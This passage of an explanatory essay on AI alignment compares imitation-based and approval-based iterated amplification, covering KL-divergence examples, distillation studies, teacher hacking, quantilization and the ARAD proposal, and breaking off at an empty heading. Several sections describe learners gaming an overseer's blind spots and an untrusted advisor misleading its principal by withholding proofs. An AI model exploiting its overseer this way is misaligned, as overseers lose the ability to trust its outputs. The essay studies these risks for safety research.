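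Approval-based amplification has HCH as its limit in one special case, where the human decides on an answer before seeing the model's. The model still learns from the human's ratings, but they measure only how close its answer came to the human's. Hubinger doubted that this would fully remove the incentive to game the rating, because seeing the model's answer might influence the human's score.

Hubinger did not think the two categories covered every possibility. For instance, developers could use imitation to build an approximation of HCH and then train a different model to get that approximation's approval.

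Christiano's preference seems to have moved toward approval. In an early 2020 comment on Hubinger's work, Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, wrote that Christiano and Ought, a research organization that tested the idea with human participants, had decided to move away from the imitative version. According to Dai, Saunders found experiments with people easier to run when they used approval, and Christiano was concerned about teams becoming too capable for the learner to copy.

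### What reinforcement learning does inside the loop

Even people who knew the scheme well were unsure what "using reinforcement learning" would involve. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised the question in the comments on William_S's post and suggested two possibilities.

Developers might infer what the amplified team is trying to achieve and then use reinforcement learning to pursue it, which would be another way to get the effect of imitation, perhaps with fewer examples. They might instead ask the team to rate an answer, or to pick the better of two, and train the learner on those judgements. Shah was quite confident that Christiano meant training on the team's judgements.

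Reinforcement learning usually deals with a long series of actions whose reward arrives late, so the learner has to work out which actions led to it. In approval training, however, the team rates each answer as soon as the learner gives it, so there seems to be no such series.

Christiano answered that the learner produces an answer one word at a time. Shah then explained how this could work. At each step the learner has the question and its answer so far, and its action is to add a word. Every action earns zero except the one that finishes the answer, which earns the team's rating. A 200-word reply so involves about 200 choices but only one reward. A second estimate, of the likely rating given the words so far, can help the learner work out which choices raised or lowered the rating.

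The training updates themselves look very similar. Let p(X) be the probability that the learner gives answer X to a certain question. In the plainest form of imitation, developers take an answer X* from the team and adjust the learner in the direction

∇ log p(X*)

which makes X* more likely. With REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that William_S used as an example, the learner produces an answer X, the team gives it a rating r(X), and developers adjust the learner in the direction

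r(X) ∇ log p(X)

The rating determines how strongly the update favors the answer. The other change is that X comes from the learner instead of the team. An answer the team would never give can therefore enter training, as the third reply to the complaint did, and become more likely if the team rates it highly.

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "imitation learning". Shah had been using the term for collecting question-and-answer pairs and training on them. Christiano used it for a broader group of methods, and normally had in mind ones that infer a reward or train against a discriminator. By his usage, a proposal that trains its learner with reinforcement learning may still count as imitation.

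A more substantial disagreement concerned what the team is allowed to do. William_S argued that with unlimited computing power the imitation and reward versions would do the same tasks in much the same way. In his imitation version, developers sample many possible answers, keep the one the team rates highest, and train the learner to produce it. Wei Dai and Shah objected that this is a search for approval. Shah wrote that to imitate the team, developers would simply collect its answers and train on them.

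William_S replied that the human the learner copies may do anything, including run that same search and return the highest-rated answer. A learner that faithfully imitates such a human will give the answer that maximizes approval, even though its training contains no reward. Developers could tell the people in the team to limit their searches, but William_S thought this might be hard to do without making the system less capable, and that somebody would first have to work out which limited searches are safe. The label "imitative" is therefore less reassuring, since an imitation learner's behavior depends on the methods its team uses.

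William_S was most optimistic about systems that combine the two signals, and gave the example of an AI that plays an Atari video game. The AI could learn to choose actions by maximizing a rating of how good each action is. It could learn to give those ratings by imitating an amplified team that first asks what information about the action's consequences would be most useful. It could learn to supply that information by maximizing a rating of how useful the information is. Such a system would use imitation for some questions but not others.

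### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What the learner copies, or what the overseer rates | Who demonstrates or rates | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCHᴾ, January 2016 | Copies a human's answer | A human who can consult HCHᴾ | Prediction |
| max-HCHᴬ, January 2016 | The human rates A's answer | A human who can consult max-HCHᴬ | Reward |
| ALBA, February 2016 | Bₙ₋₁ rates Aₙ's action | The clerk in round one, then the previous learner with memory and many steps | Reward |
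| *alba* code, main version | Copies the overseer's actions and receives ratings for its own | A human, then a slower amplified system | Imitation and reward together |
| *alba* code, Memoizer version | Copies stored actions exactly | A human, then a slower amplified system | A record of past actions |
| Christiano's slides, January 2017 | Depends on the method | An expert, then the expert working with the agent | Imitation, feedback or inverse reinforcement learning |
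| General scheme, March 2017 | Depends on how developers obtain the reward | H consulting many copies of the previous learner | Reward from ratings, resemblance or inferred goals |
| AlphaGo Zero comparison, October 2017 | Copies the amplified system's decision | The amplified system | Prediction |
| First experiments, 2018 | Copies the amplified system's answers | A hand-written program, or a learned model of it, consulting the learner | Imitation |
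| Imitative amplification, as Hubinger defined it in 2020 | Copies the answer of Amp(M) | A human with access to M | Imitation |
| Approval-based amplification, as Hubinger defined it in 2020 | Amp(M) rates M's answer | A human with access to M | Reward |

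## What happens when the learner cannot do what it is copying?

Amplification is meant to make the team better than the AI that helped to form it, so in every round the learner copies something stronger than itself. A learner that has to answer in one quick step may be unable to reproduce a reply that took a clerk and fifty helpers an afternoon. Christiano introduced the problem with an example about one person and one robot, but he later wrote that he had meant *Against mimicry* mostly for the case of copying an amplified agent.

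When a learner cannot match the demonstration, training pushes it towards the closest behavior it can produce, which may be a bad one.

### The robot that drops the blocks

In the post's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 percent of attempts, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5 percent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot cannot stack that fast. It can either succeed in ten seconds or fail almost exactly as the person does. Anyone who wants a stack of blocks would choose the slow success. But failing is the better imitation, because the person sometimes fails that way and never stacks slowly.

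A common measure of the distance between two patterns of behavior, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, makes this exact. If q(x) is the probability that the robot produces outcome x, and p(x) is the probability that the person does, the divergence from robot to person is

Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

in units called nats, and it is zero when the two behave identically. For a robot that always fails, the sum has one term, ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. For a robot that always stacks slowly, the one term is ln(1/0), which is infinite. Even one slow success in a thousand attempts makes the sum infinite, so constant failure is the only thing the robot can do that gets a finite score.

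Measuring from person to robot swaps p and q, and ordinary training on demonstrations reduces the divergence in this direction. The person's quick successes now contribute 0.95 ln(0.95/0), which is infinite because the robot never succeeds quickly. The total is therefore infinite whatever else the robot does, so the measure cannot distinguish a useful robot from a useless one.

Developers can remove the infinities by smoothing, which gives every outcome at least a small probability. The table uses 0.1 percent for outcomes that would otherwise have zero probability.

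| Divergence, in nats | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to person | 3.0 | Infinite |
| Person to robot | Infinite | Infinite |
| Robot to person, smoothing the person's behavior | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Person to robot, smoothing the robot's behavior | 6.4 | 6.7 |

Failing still scores better than succeeding, though only narrowly in the last row. In the third row, the robot would score slightly better still by mixing the two and failing 98 percent of the time. To make success the better choice there, developers would have to give slow stacking a higher probability than the 5 percent the person gives to failing. Nothing in the demonstrations supports such a number, so the developers would be adding their own judgement that a standing tower matters more than speed.

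Other measures have a similar problem. The robot is most likely to do the same thing as the person on a given attempt if it always fails, and even then the chance is only 5 percent. A judge who sees one attempt and guesses whose it was will be right every time against the slow robot and 97.5 percent of the time against the one that always fails. If we count only correct guesses, a robot that fails just 5 percent of the time does as well as one that always fails, but the logarithmic score commonly used to train such judges again favors constant failure.

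Christiano concluded that a copycat of this kind gives no guarantee that it "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that its users would not want that guarantee, because the right behavior for the robot is something the person never does. He thought the most obvious response was to go back to maximizing a score, such as a rater's opinion of how well the robot reproduced the intended behavior, but that brings back the problems of reward.

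### What a good predictor would do

Michael Cohen, of Cohen and Hutter, did not accept that imitation has this flaw. In a reply to Christiano's posts, he asked why a good approximation of the best possible prediction would not be enough. He had in mind a Bayesian predictor, which considers many hypotheses about a person's behavior and gives more weight to those that have predicted it well. Such an imitator could fail as the robot does if it had too few examples or approximated badly, but it would learn every human ability it is able to learn. Cohen thought that asking it to find its own way to complete the task was just wishing for a safe and more capable kind of AI.

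The reply works better for text than for robots. A good predictor would soon assign quick stacking the correct probability of 95 percent, and the robot would have trouble only when its arm had to carry out the prediction. A system that writes letters can write any word it can predict, and more data or a larger network may close many of the gaps between it and its demonstrator.

Some gaps will remain in the loop because the team does more work than the learner has time for. Suppose the clerk's team adds up three years of disputed charges and always states the right total. The learner cannot do the sum, but it can narrow the answer to 100 whole-dollar amounts, and a well-calibrated predictor gives each a 1 percent chance. When developers sample a reply from those probabilities, the letter states one amount as plainly as the team would have, and it is wrong 99 times in 100. The customer would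 be better off with "I could not add these up", but the team never writes that, so the predictor gives it no chance. This is the same problem as slow stacking. The predictor's letters are usually false even though it has learned all it can, as Cohen said it would.

Developers could have software withhold any reply the predictor is this uncertain about. That would help, but they would have to decide separately what the system should do when it cannot rely on imitation.

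### Failures that pass for success

A fallen pile of blocks is easy to see, but in Christiano's plagiarism example, a learner that cannot draw an original picture may fail without any visible sign. If the discriminator does not detect the copying, a copied picture scores as high as an original one, and training appears to have worked.

The false totals could get through in the same way. A discriminator that is no better at arithmetic than the learner may not be able to tell apart two fluent letters with plausible numbers. The team could check the sum, but distillation is supposed to replace the team, which is slow and expensive.

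The two examples need different repairs because the measure detects an unimportant difference in speed with the blocks but misses a very important difference with the picture. A looser comparison might help the robot, but it would make plagiarism even harder to detect.

### Meeting halfway

If the learner cannot copy the demonstrator, the demonstrator can act more like the learner. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets this up as a game with three players. Hugh, a person, must complete the task every time but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, the AI that is learning the task. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, another AI, looks at their work and guesses who did it.

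In the block example, Eva soon learns that only Hugh finishes in three seconds, so Hugh slows down to ten. Arthur can now succeed while looking like Hugh. Dropping the blocks no longer helps Arthur, because Hugh always completes the task in this game and Eva can recognize a fallen pile.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game. Hugh sometimes collects a star, which Arthur cannot learn to do, and Eva learns the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Training then pushes Arthur to try to collect stars, and it may end up with very few points even if it could have scored as well as Hugh in other ways. Hugh can inspect the rule and stop collecting stars, and Eva then has to look for another difference.

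Christiano called what Arthur can learn this way the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. The intersection can do a task only if Eva cannot learn to divide the ways of doing it into two sets, one containing only methods Hugh cannot learn and the other only methods Arthur cannot learn. If she can, neither player can pass for the other while completing the task, and training stalls. The intersection may be much weaker than either player. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but their intersection cannot move at all.

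In normal use, Arthur's action goes ahead without Hugh. Occasionally the system pauses before acting, and Hugh produces his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva sees both and guesses which is which. If she is right, she gains a point and Arthur loses one, and the reverse happens if she is wrong. Arthur trains to choose each action as though this check were about to happen.

Christiano had several doubts. Hugh has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, so Eva's model must be fairly easy to interpret, or Hugh must get many tries. Hugh may also find it harder to come up with a method Arthur can carry out than to do the task himself. Experiments with adversarial training had already shown that Eva and Arthur need to stay at roughly equal strength. Finally, the abilities Hugh and Arthur share can fall short of Arthur's own, so a further series of improvements would have to make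 up the difference. Christiano was less confident in this series than in the one he proposed for approval.

Cohen thought the scheme looked like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. That seems too harsh for the blocks example, where plain imitation produces a robot that drops the blocks. The criticism is stronger in the loop, where the whole amplified team takes Hugh's place. If the team may use only methods that the learner can follow, it loses some of the gains from amplification even before distillation begins.

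Christiano also pointed out that researchers do something like this without planning to, because they choose tasks and methods that existing systems can imitate. He thought the main problem with mimicry was practical, since learning to imitate is often harder than reaching the same goal another way. He did not expect this problem to become radically more difficult as AI improved.

### How one slip leads to another

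Each word in a letter depends on the words already written. If the learner puts a wrong total in its second sentence, it must continue from an opening the team would never have written, and the team's letters contain no examples of what to do next. Researchers first studied this problem in systems that steer vehicles or play games. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake a learner may face situations completely unlike any in the demonstrations, so that its errors compound.

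*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a well-known bound on how much performance the learner loses. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner guesses the action wrongly with probability ε. Over H steps the learner has H chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to H steps if the learner never recovers. The total loss is therefore at most about εH², so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 200 steps, the bound is 40 steps' worth of performance. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the loss would be 0.2 steps' worth.

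This worst case is avoidable if the learner is capable enough. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitators trained to give high probability to each demonstrated step, as language models are. They proved that the number of demonstrations these imitators need does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided the total reward at stake stays fixed. But their main result assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly, and we have no reason to expect that in the loop.

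*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes training without that assumption. Let d be the distance, on a standard scale, between the demonstrator and the best imitation the learner could represent. Training can settle on an imitation at a distance of about d × H, up to the maximum the scale allows. In the worst case, the learner gives no probability to something the demonstrator does. The training loss then becomes infinite, as it does for the robot that never stacks quickly, and the result can be arbitrarily bad.

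Smoothing prevents infinite losses if developers can see the demonstrator's probabilities at every step. They could do this for a model but hardly for a team that includes a person. Smoothing does not remove the growth with length, which Rohatgi and colleagues proved affects any method that adds up a separate loss for each word. Another method avoids this growth in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

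Imitation errors can grow faster in physical tasks than in text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of a task when actions vary smoothly, as a robot's do, but at most polynomially when actions are separate symbols such as words. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but may be unable to reach that point, in which case practicing from there is wasted. A learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to act to find out which ones are serious. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found that such a learner does better when it practices from a wider range of situations, including ones it can reach.

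### Correcting the learner's own drafts

As a remedy, the 2010 paper proposed DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act and asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation the learner reaches. In the loop, the learner would draft a letter, and the team would say what it would write next at each point in the draft. Developers of language models use a similar method called on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next word.

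There is a theoretical case for letting a student ask about its own attempts when teachers are unreliable, as amplified teams sometimes will be. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered a good teacher whose choices are sometimes randomly corrupted. The number of fixed demonstrations a student needs to match the uncorrupted teacher may grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the student can ask about its own attempts, the number grows only polynomially.

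But a teacher shown a bad draft may not correct it. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 904 competition mathematics problems that it often got wrong. The student's accuracy fell in all eight setups they counted, even though its word probabilities moved closer to the teacher's during training. They attribute this to the teacher predicting how a faulty half-solution would continue, which teaches the student to continue it too. The main test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one setup changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The same method raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6 to 48.2 percent. A team that includes a person could stop and point out the error, which is harder to do through next-word probabilities.

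The direction of the KL divergence matters here as well. On-policy distillation usually reduces the divergence from student to teacher, the direction in which the robot did best by always failing. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, traced how this can go wrong. In a common version, the student samples a word, and training raises or lowers that word's probability, p, according to how much the teacher disagrees. For a small update, the change in p is roughly proportional to

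|A| p(1 − p)²

where A is the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for the word. For the same A, a word with a probability of 0.3 moves on the order of a hundred times as far as one with a probability of 0.001. A word that the teacher favors and the student almost never writes therefore hardly gains at all, and the student rarely samples it in the first place.

As a result, the student can overlap closely with the teacher word by word while its answers become long and repetitive, which Zhang and colleagues call "spurious agreement". They reversed the direction of the divergence wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred words. This raised average accuracy on mathematics by 1.38 to 2.50 percentage points, a useful but modest gain.

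The student may not need to keep producing new drafts either. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that a single batch of drafts from the untrained student often works better. It also notes that the later parts of long drafts can drift so far from the teacher's own writing that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable. If a single batch also works for iterated amplification, the team could comment on that batch instead of staying available throughout training.

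### Teachers that a student can follow

If the gap between student and teacher causes the trouble, improving the teacher could make the student worse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this on language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For a given student, improving the teacher widened the gap between them, which helped the student at first but eventually harmed it. They call this effect the capacity gap and attribute it both to what the student can represent and to how well training can find it, so size is only part of the explanation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher for a student also depends on how much training the student gets.

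The same thing can happen with worked solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, reflective solutions with short ones, and solutions by a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions by a 3-billion-parameter one. These are the average scores on five tests for four of the students:

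| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest student did better with the easier material, while the two largest did better with the harder material. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. This is a simple form of meeting halfway, in which developers adjust the demonstrations and no game is needed.

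A teacher's reasoning can also be too short for the student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers that were almost equally accurate, at 58.98 and 58.92 percent. The second had been trained further to keep its reasoning short. Using this teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96 to 56.88 percent, probably because the student learned to skip steps it still needed.

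*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that the capacity gap between teacher and student does not always matter in practice, and that the advantages of a stronger teacher, especially the additional training data it provides, can outweigh it. The paper recommends checking that distillation has improved the student at all and then, if the candidate teachers differ substantially, using the better one.

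A teacher's similarity to the student may matter more than its strength. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three students with a total of seven teachers. Two teachers were versions of the student improved by reinforcement learning, and with these the student closed 77.4 and 70.7 percent of the accuracy gap. With the five larger teachers, students closed between 13.0 and 47.5 percent, and training stalled while they still differed substantially from the teacher. The lowest figure came from a 4-billion-parameter student learning code from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Zhao and colleagues tried first training the student on the teacher's written answers in two cases, and it did not help, although Zhang and colleagues found that it gave students a better start. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar view of teachers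 from other experiments, concluding that the best one has reasoning that is "both advanced and bridgeable" for the student.

An amplified team has something in common with both kinds of teacher. Its helpers are copies of the previous learner, so if developers start the next learner from that same network, much of the team's work will resemble its own output. But while the student can certainly represent an improved version of itself, which is a single network of the same design, it may not be able to represent a person coordinating fifty helpers. Zhao and colleagues' proof covers only teachers that the student could become through a small change to its own parameters. If their results carry over, developers should amplify a little at a time, with perhaps ten helpers instead of a thousand, and accept that more rounds give errors more chances to pass from one learner to the next.

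## Is copying the overseer safer than seeking its approval?

An imitator has trouble when it can't match its demonstrator. Approval training avoids much of this trouble, because a rater can reward a robot for stacking blocks even if it does so slowly. But the overseer's ratings can be mistaken, and Wei Dai argued in several online discussions with Christiano and others that approval training will tend to find behavior that the overseer wrongly rates highly.

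### A search that nobody intends

Suppose the clerk's team mistakenly gives a very high rating to any letter that contains a certain meaningless sentence. At first, the learner writes that sentence in one of every 100,000 letters. If the team rates ten million letters during training, the sentence would appear about a hundred times at that rate. But each high rating makes the sentence more likely, so the learner may eventually put it in almost every letter.

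This learner does not know about the blind spot and has no plan to deceive anyone. Dai stressed that the training process searches for a flaw by trying many answers and reinforcing whatever scores well. Watching the learner's reasoning for signs of an attack might not help, because unrelated reasoning could happen to lead to an answer the overseer misjudges.

An imitator trained on the team's own letters is under no such pressure, because the team never writes the meaningless sentence. Christiano agreed on this point, and wrote in a later discussion that a system trained on human ratings may find creative and harmful ways to earn them.

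*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, splits this risk into how able a system would be to exploit the helper AI used to align it and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rates imitative amplification high on ability, low on incentive and medium overall. These ratings are subjective, but they match Dai's argument, since imitation leaves the team's blind spots in place and removes a reason to look for them.

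William_S accepted that training could exploit the team, but thought this could happen with imitation too, because developers in his imitation version also search for the answer the team rates highest. He hoped the team could avoid accepting bad answers, either by using more computing power to examine each new answer than it used on the last, or by rejecting many good answers to be sure of rejecting the bad ones. He had not shown that either approach would work.

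Hubinger was more hopeful about catching the problem during training. If training changes the learner slowly, an amplified earlier version could notice a flaw developing, and developers could retrain from just before it appeared. Dai replied that a crude training process with enough computing power might eventually find every flaw, and that better training methods might make sudden jumps.

### Christiano's case for fixing the flaws

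Christiano's main reply was that developers will have to repair the overseer's weaknesses whichever way they train the learner. He wrote that trying many actions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value is "a pretty good algorithm", and that a system that cannot use it will lose to systems that can. A company with a perfect imitator could still improve its letters by having the imitator write a hundred drafts and sending the one the team rates highest, but if one draft contained the meaningless sentence, the team would rate it highest and the company would send it.

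Amplification also involves search. When the clerk asks fifty helpers to suggest a settlement and picks the one that seems best, the team is optimizing for the clerk's judgement. A bad suggestion that appeals to the clerk can become the team's answer, and a faithful imitator will learn to give it. Christiano hoped to deal with such weaknesses mostly through security amplification, a way of making the team harder to fool than its members.

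Dai thought a search by the overseer was likely to be safer than one by the training process. The overseer knows the particular case and can decide how many suggestions to compare and which kinds to avoid. The clerk might look at five drafts and stop. If one draft in 100,000 is bad, the chance that the clerk sees a bad one is about 0.005 percent. A training process can't make these decisions case by case, so its designers have to set its limits in advance and apply them to every situation.

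This is an advantage for imitation, but it may shrink as the loop continues. With ten helpers at every level, one answer from A₆ combines 1,111,111 contributions. If each involves comparing five drafts, the full tree contains about 5.6 million drafts. They answer many different subquestions, so they are not all chances to hit the same flaw, but the team is no longer doing the small, careful search that made the clerk look safe.

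Christiano later broadened his point. He doubted that banning reinforcement learning would work, because systems can also game a reward by planning against a learned model, by predicting which actions earn a high reward, or through Expert Iteration. Preventing all of these would require closely monitoring every use of AI, not only training. He suggested that developers might do better to reward smaller models for how they work than to have bigger models imitate.

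### Ratings with a penalty for straying

Developers can combine the two signals. They first train the learner to imitate the team as well as it can, and then reward it for high ratings while penalizing it for moving away from that attempted imitation. The learner tries to maximize

average rating − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the learner to the original imitator and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the imitator gives reply x with probability p₀(x) and the team rates it r(x), the best possible learner gives it with a probability proportional to

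p₀(x) exp(r(x) / β)

Suppose the imitator writes a flawed reply to one letter in a million. The team mistakenly rates that reply 1.0 and rates all the imitator's other replies 0.8.

| Strength of penalty, β | How often the best learner writes the flawed reply |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007% |
| 0.02 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% |

The penalty protects well at 0.1 and barely at all at 0.01. Choosing a safe value in advance would require knowing roughly how rare the worst flaws are and how badly the team overrates them.

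Dai suggested another method, quantilization. The system chooses at random from, say, the top-rated 1 percent of replies the imitator would write, rather than seeking the highest rating. No reply is then more than 100 times as likely as it was under imitation, so the flawed one appears at most once in 10,000 letters, however highly the team rates it.

Both methods suppress good discoveries as well as bad ones, because neither can distinguish a rare excellent reply from a rare one that fools the team. Dai asked how cautious the system would have to be, and how much performance it would lose. Christiano described such fixes as "tricky but maybe helpful". Both methods also depend on good imitation. If the learner failed to copy the team's arithmetic and usually states a wrong total, a strong penalty will tend to preserve that error.

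Hubinger preferred another combination, in which the model learns its answers by imitating the team and a separate signal rewards it for being transparent to the team's inspection. Dai was much more optimistic about this arrangement than about Christiano's plan, because only the inspection would be open to gaming. As Dai understood it, Christiano's plan used reward for the answers as well.

### When the overseer sometimes fails

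Reward has an advantage when the overseer makes random errors. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and on 1 percent of occasions the overseer fails and gives an arbitrary rating. For any reply, the average rating is

0.99 × correct rating + 0.01 × arbitrary rating

so the failures can change it by at most 0.01. A learner that maximizes the average will choose a reply whose correct rating is at most about 0.0101 below the best available.

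If 1 percent of the letters the same overseer writes are disastrous, a perfect imitator will also write disastrous letters, about 100 in every 10,000. Developers could reduce that number by always using the most likely letter instead of sampling one, but this may not work when good letters vary a lot and bad ones are alike.

The calculation assumes that the overseer has the same small chance of failing on every reply, so it doesn't apply to the meaningless sentence, which the team overrates every time. Approval training therefore works well when the overseer is slightly unreliable, but much worse when the overseer is insecure, meaning that somebody or something can find an input on which it fails, because the training keeps searching for such inputs. An imitator copies the overseer's random failures but doesn't search for the rare inputs that cause it to fail.

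### Getting closer to the teacher and further from the truth

An imitator that sees only its teacher's work can still go wrong if the teacher is an imperfect copy of something else. This is the normal situation in iterated amplification, because the helpers in each team are copies. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student could come to resemble its teacher more while resembling the original less.

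The experiments used three language models. An "oracle" stood in for the truth, a teacher learned from the oracle's answers, and a student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The clerk corresponds to the oracle, the first imitator to the teacher, and the second to the student. In the main experiment, the teacher was T5-large, the student was the smaller T5-base, and the task was to summarize news articles.

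The student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's summaries. Its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. They saw the same pattern with three different measures of distance, and also in translation and instruction following, although in those tasks the distance from the teacher sometimes leveled off.

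Here the student was still getting better at matching the teacher on new examples, whereas in ordinary overfitting a student that has memorized its examples gets worse at this. A company that checked its second imitator only against the first would therefore have seen nothing wrong. One combination, T5-large teaching the much smaller T5-small, did look like ordinary overfitting.

The training data made a large difference:

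| Answers the student trains on | Distance from the oracle in the summarizing task |
|---|---|
| One fixed teacher answer for each prompt | Falls, then rises |
| The same number of fixed answers, for half or a fifth as many prompts | Worse than with all the prompts |
| Two or three fixed teacher answers for each prompt | Better than with one |
| 90% fixed answers, 10% fresh ones from the student | Levels off |
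| At least 50% fresh answers from the student | No teacher hacking |
| Only fresh answers, from the teacher or the student | Keeps falling |

Fixed data also did no harm if the student made only one to three passes over it. Tiapkin and colleagues found a warning sign that developers can use without an oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher falls along a straight line on a log-log plot of distance against training time. Teacher hacking appeared when the curve for fixed data departed from that line.

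These results qualify the claim that copying is free of exploitation, but they make a weaker case against copying than Dai makes against reward. The experiments measured distance from an oracle and did not look for harmful answers. The problem arose because the student had trained too long on a limited sample of the teacher's work, not because it was searching for outputs the teacher would misjudge. More varied data fixed it. Collecting that data would be harder in iterated amplification, where the team has to spend time on every new answer or comment on a student's draft.

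### Loops that a teacher agrees with

Training on the student's own drafts does not always prevent the problem and can cause a different version of it. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation in mathematics. As training went on, the share of solutions with repetitive loops rose from 16.8 to 48.4 percent on a fixed set of problems. In one case, a student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

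The teacher did not correct the repetition because it was predicting how the student's draft would continue, and after several repetitions the most likely continuation is another one. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher drafts that had fallen into a loop, it continued the loop in 93 percent of cases. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. Training uses this divergence to measure how closely the student copies the teacher, so the looping student counted as an almost perfect copy.

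The damage was greatest when student and teacher started far apart. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained by an 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 6.9 percent on nine mathematics tests both before and after distillation, while the teacher averaged 36.6 percent. After training, 65.5 percent of the student's solutions had no final answer in the required format. In a more closely matched pair, the student improved from 37.1 to 45.7 percent, close to the teacher's 49.2 percent.

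Yu and colleagues partly repaired the method by limiting how much words the teacher rates very unlikely can affect training, and by training the student directly on the words the teacher prefers. This raised the weaker student's score to 20.3 percent. The score also depended on where the teacher gave feedback. Training only on the 20 percent of positions where the models disagreed most gave 14.6 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for the 60 percent of positions where they agreed most.

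On-policy distillation is imitation, but its update has the same form as the REINFORCE update used in approval training, with the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities replacing the rating. Something like Dai's problem can therefore occur in a system trained only to copy. It is less clear how strongly the training favors loops. The update scores each word separately, so it gives no direct credit to a word that leads into a loop, and Yu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about how the loops begin. Their experiments show that once a student is in a loop, the teacher's signal does little to get it out.

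A clerk who saw the same sentence 149 times would stop reading and mark the letter as a failure. A team that includes a person may be much less likely to agree with such repetition than a teacher that only predicts the next word. But an imitator that trains only on the team's own letters avoids the risk entirely, though it doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

### A return to imitation in 2025

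Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed another imitation-based scheme, Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD). A person, the principal, works with an AI advisor slightly smarter than the person. A strict protocol controls which advice the principal may use. Developers record what the pair does, train a successor to imitate it, and make the successor the principal for a slightly smarter advisor.

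ARAD gains intelligence by training a better advisor, so it does not have to rely on copies of the previous system as iterated amplification does. The advisor may be untrustworthy, so the protocol has to ensure that its advice does not harm the principal on average. Wyeth illustrated this with an example in which the principal can take $6 or bet on ten encoded numbers. One of the ten is drawn at random, and the bet pays $10 if that number has a 1 in a certain place when decoded. The principal cannot decode the numbers but can check a decoding that the advisor provides.

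If the advisor decodes seven numbers that all pay, the bet is worth at least $7 and the principal should take it. If it decodes only five, the principal can count on just $5, because the advisor may be hiding five that don't pay. Now suppose the principal knows that the other five use a code too hard for the advisor to break. The advisor cannot have chosen which ones to hide, so each still has a 50 percent chance of paying, and the bet is worth

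0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50

Wyeth wanted to extend this reasoning to more useful advice. At first, the advisor would only prove or disprove statements that the principal chose, so it could mislead the principal only by withholding a proof. Much of the mathematics remained to be done, and Wyeth estimated about a 25 percent chance of catastrophic failure even if developers did everything right.

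ARAD uses imitation for the distillation step because Wyeth accepts Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation probably won't cause human extinction. Most of the plan could work without imitation, but it would be less competitive. Wyeth later came to doubt that ARAD was workable by itself, because a language model may do a huge amount of calculation during training and store the results, which makes it hard to know what an advisor cannot work out.

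### Copying a person who is still learning

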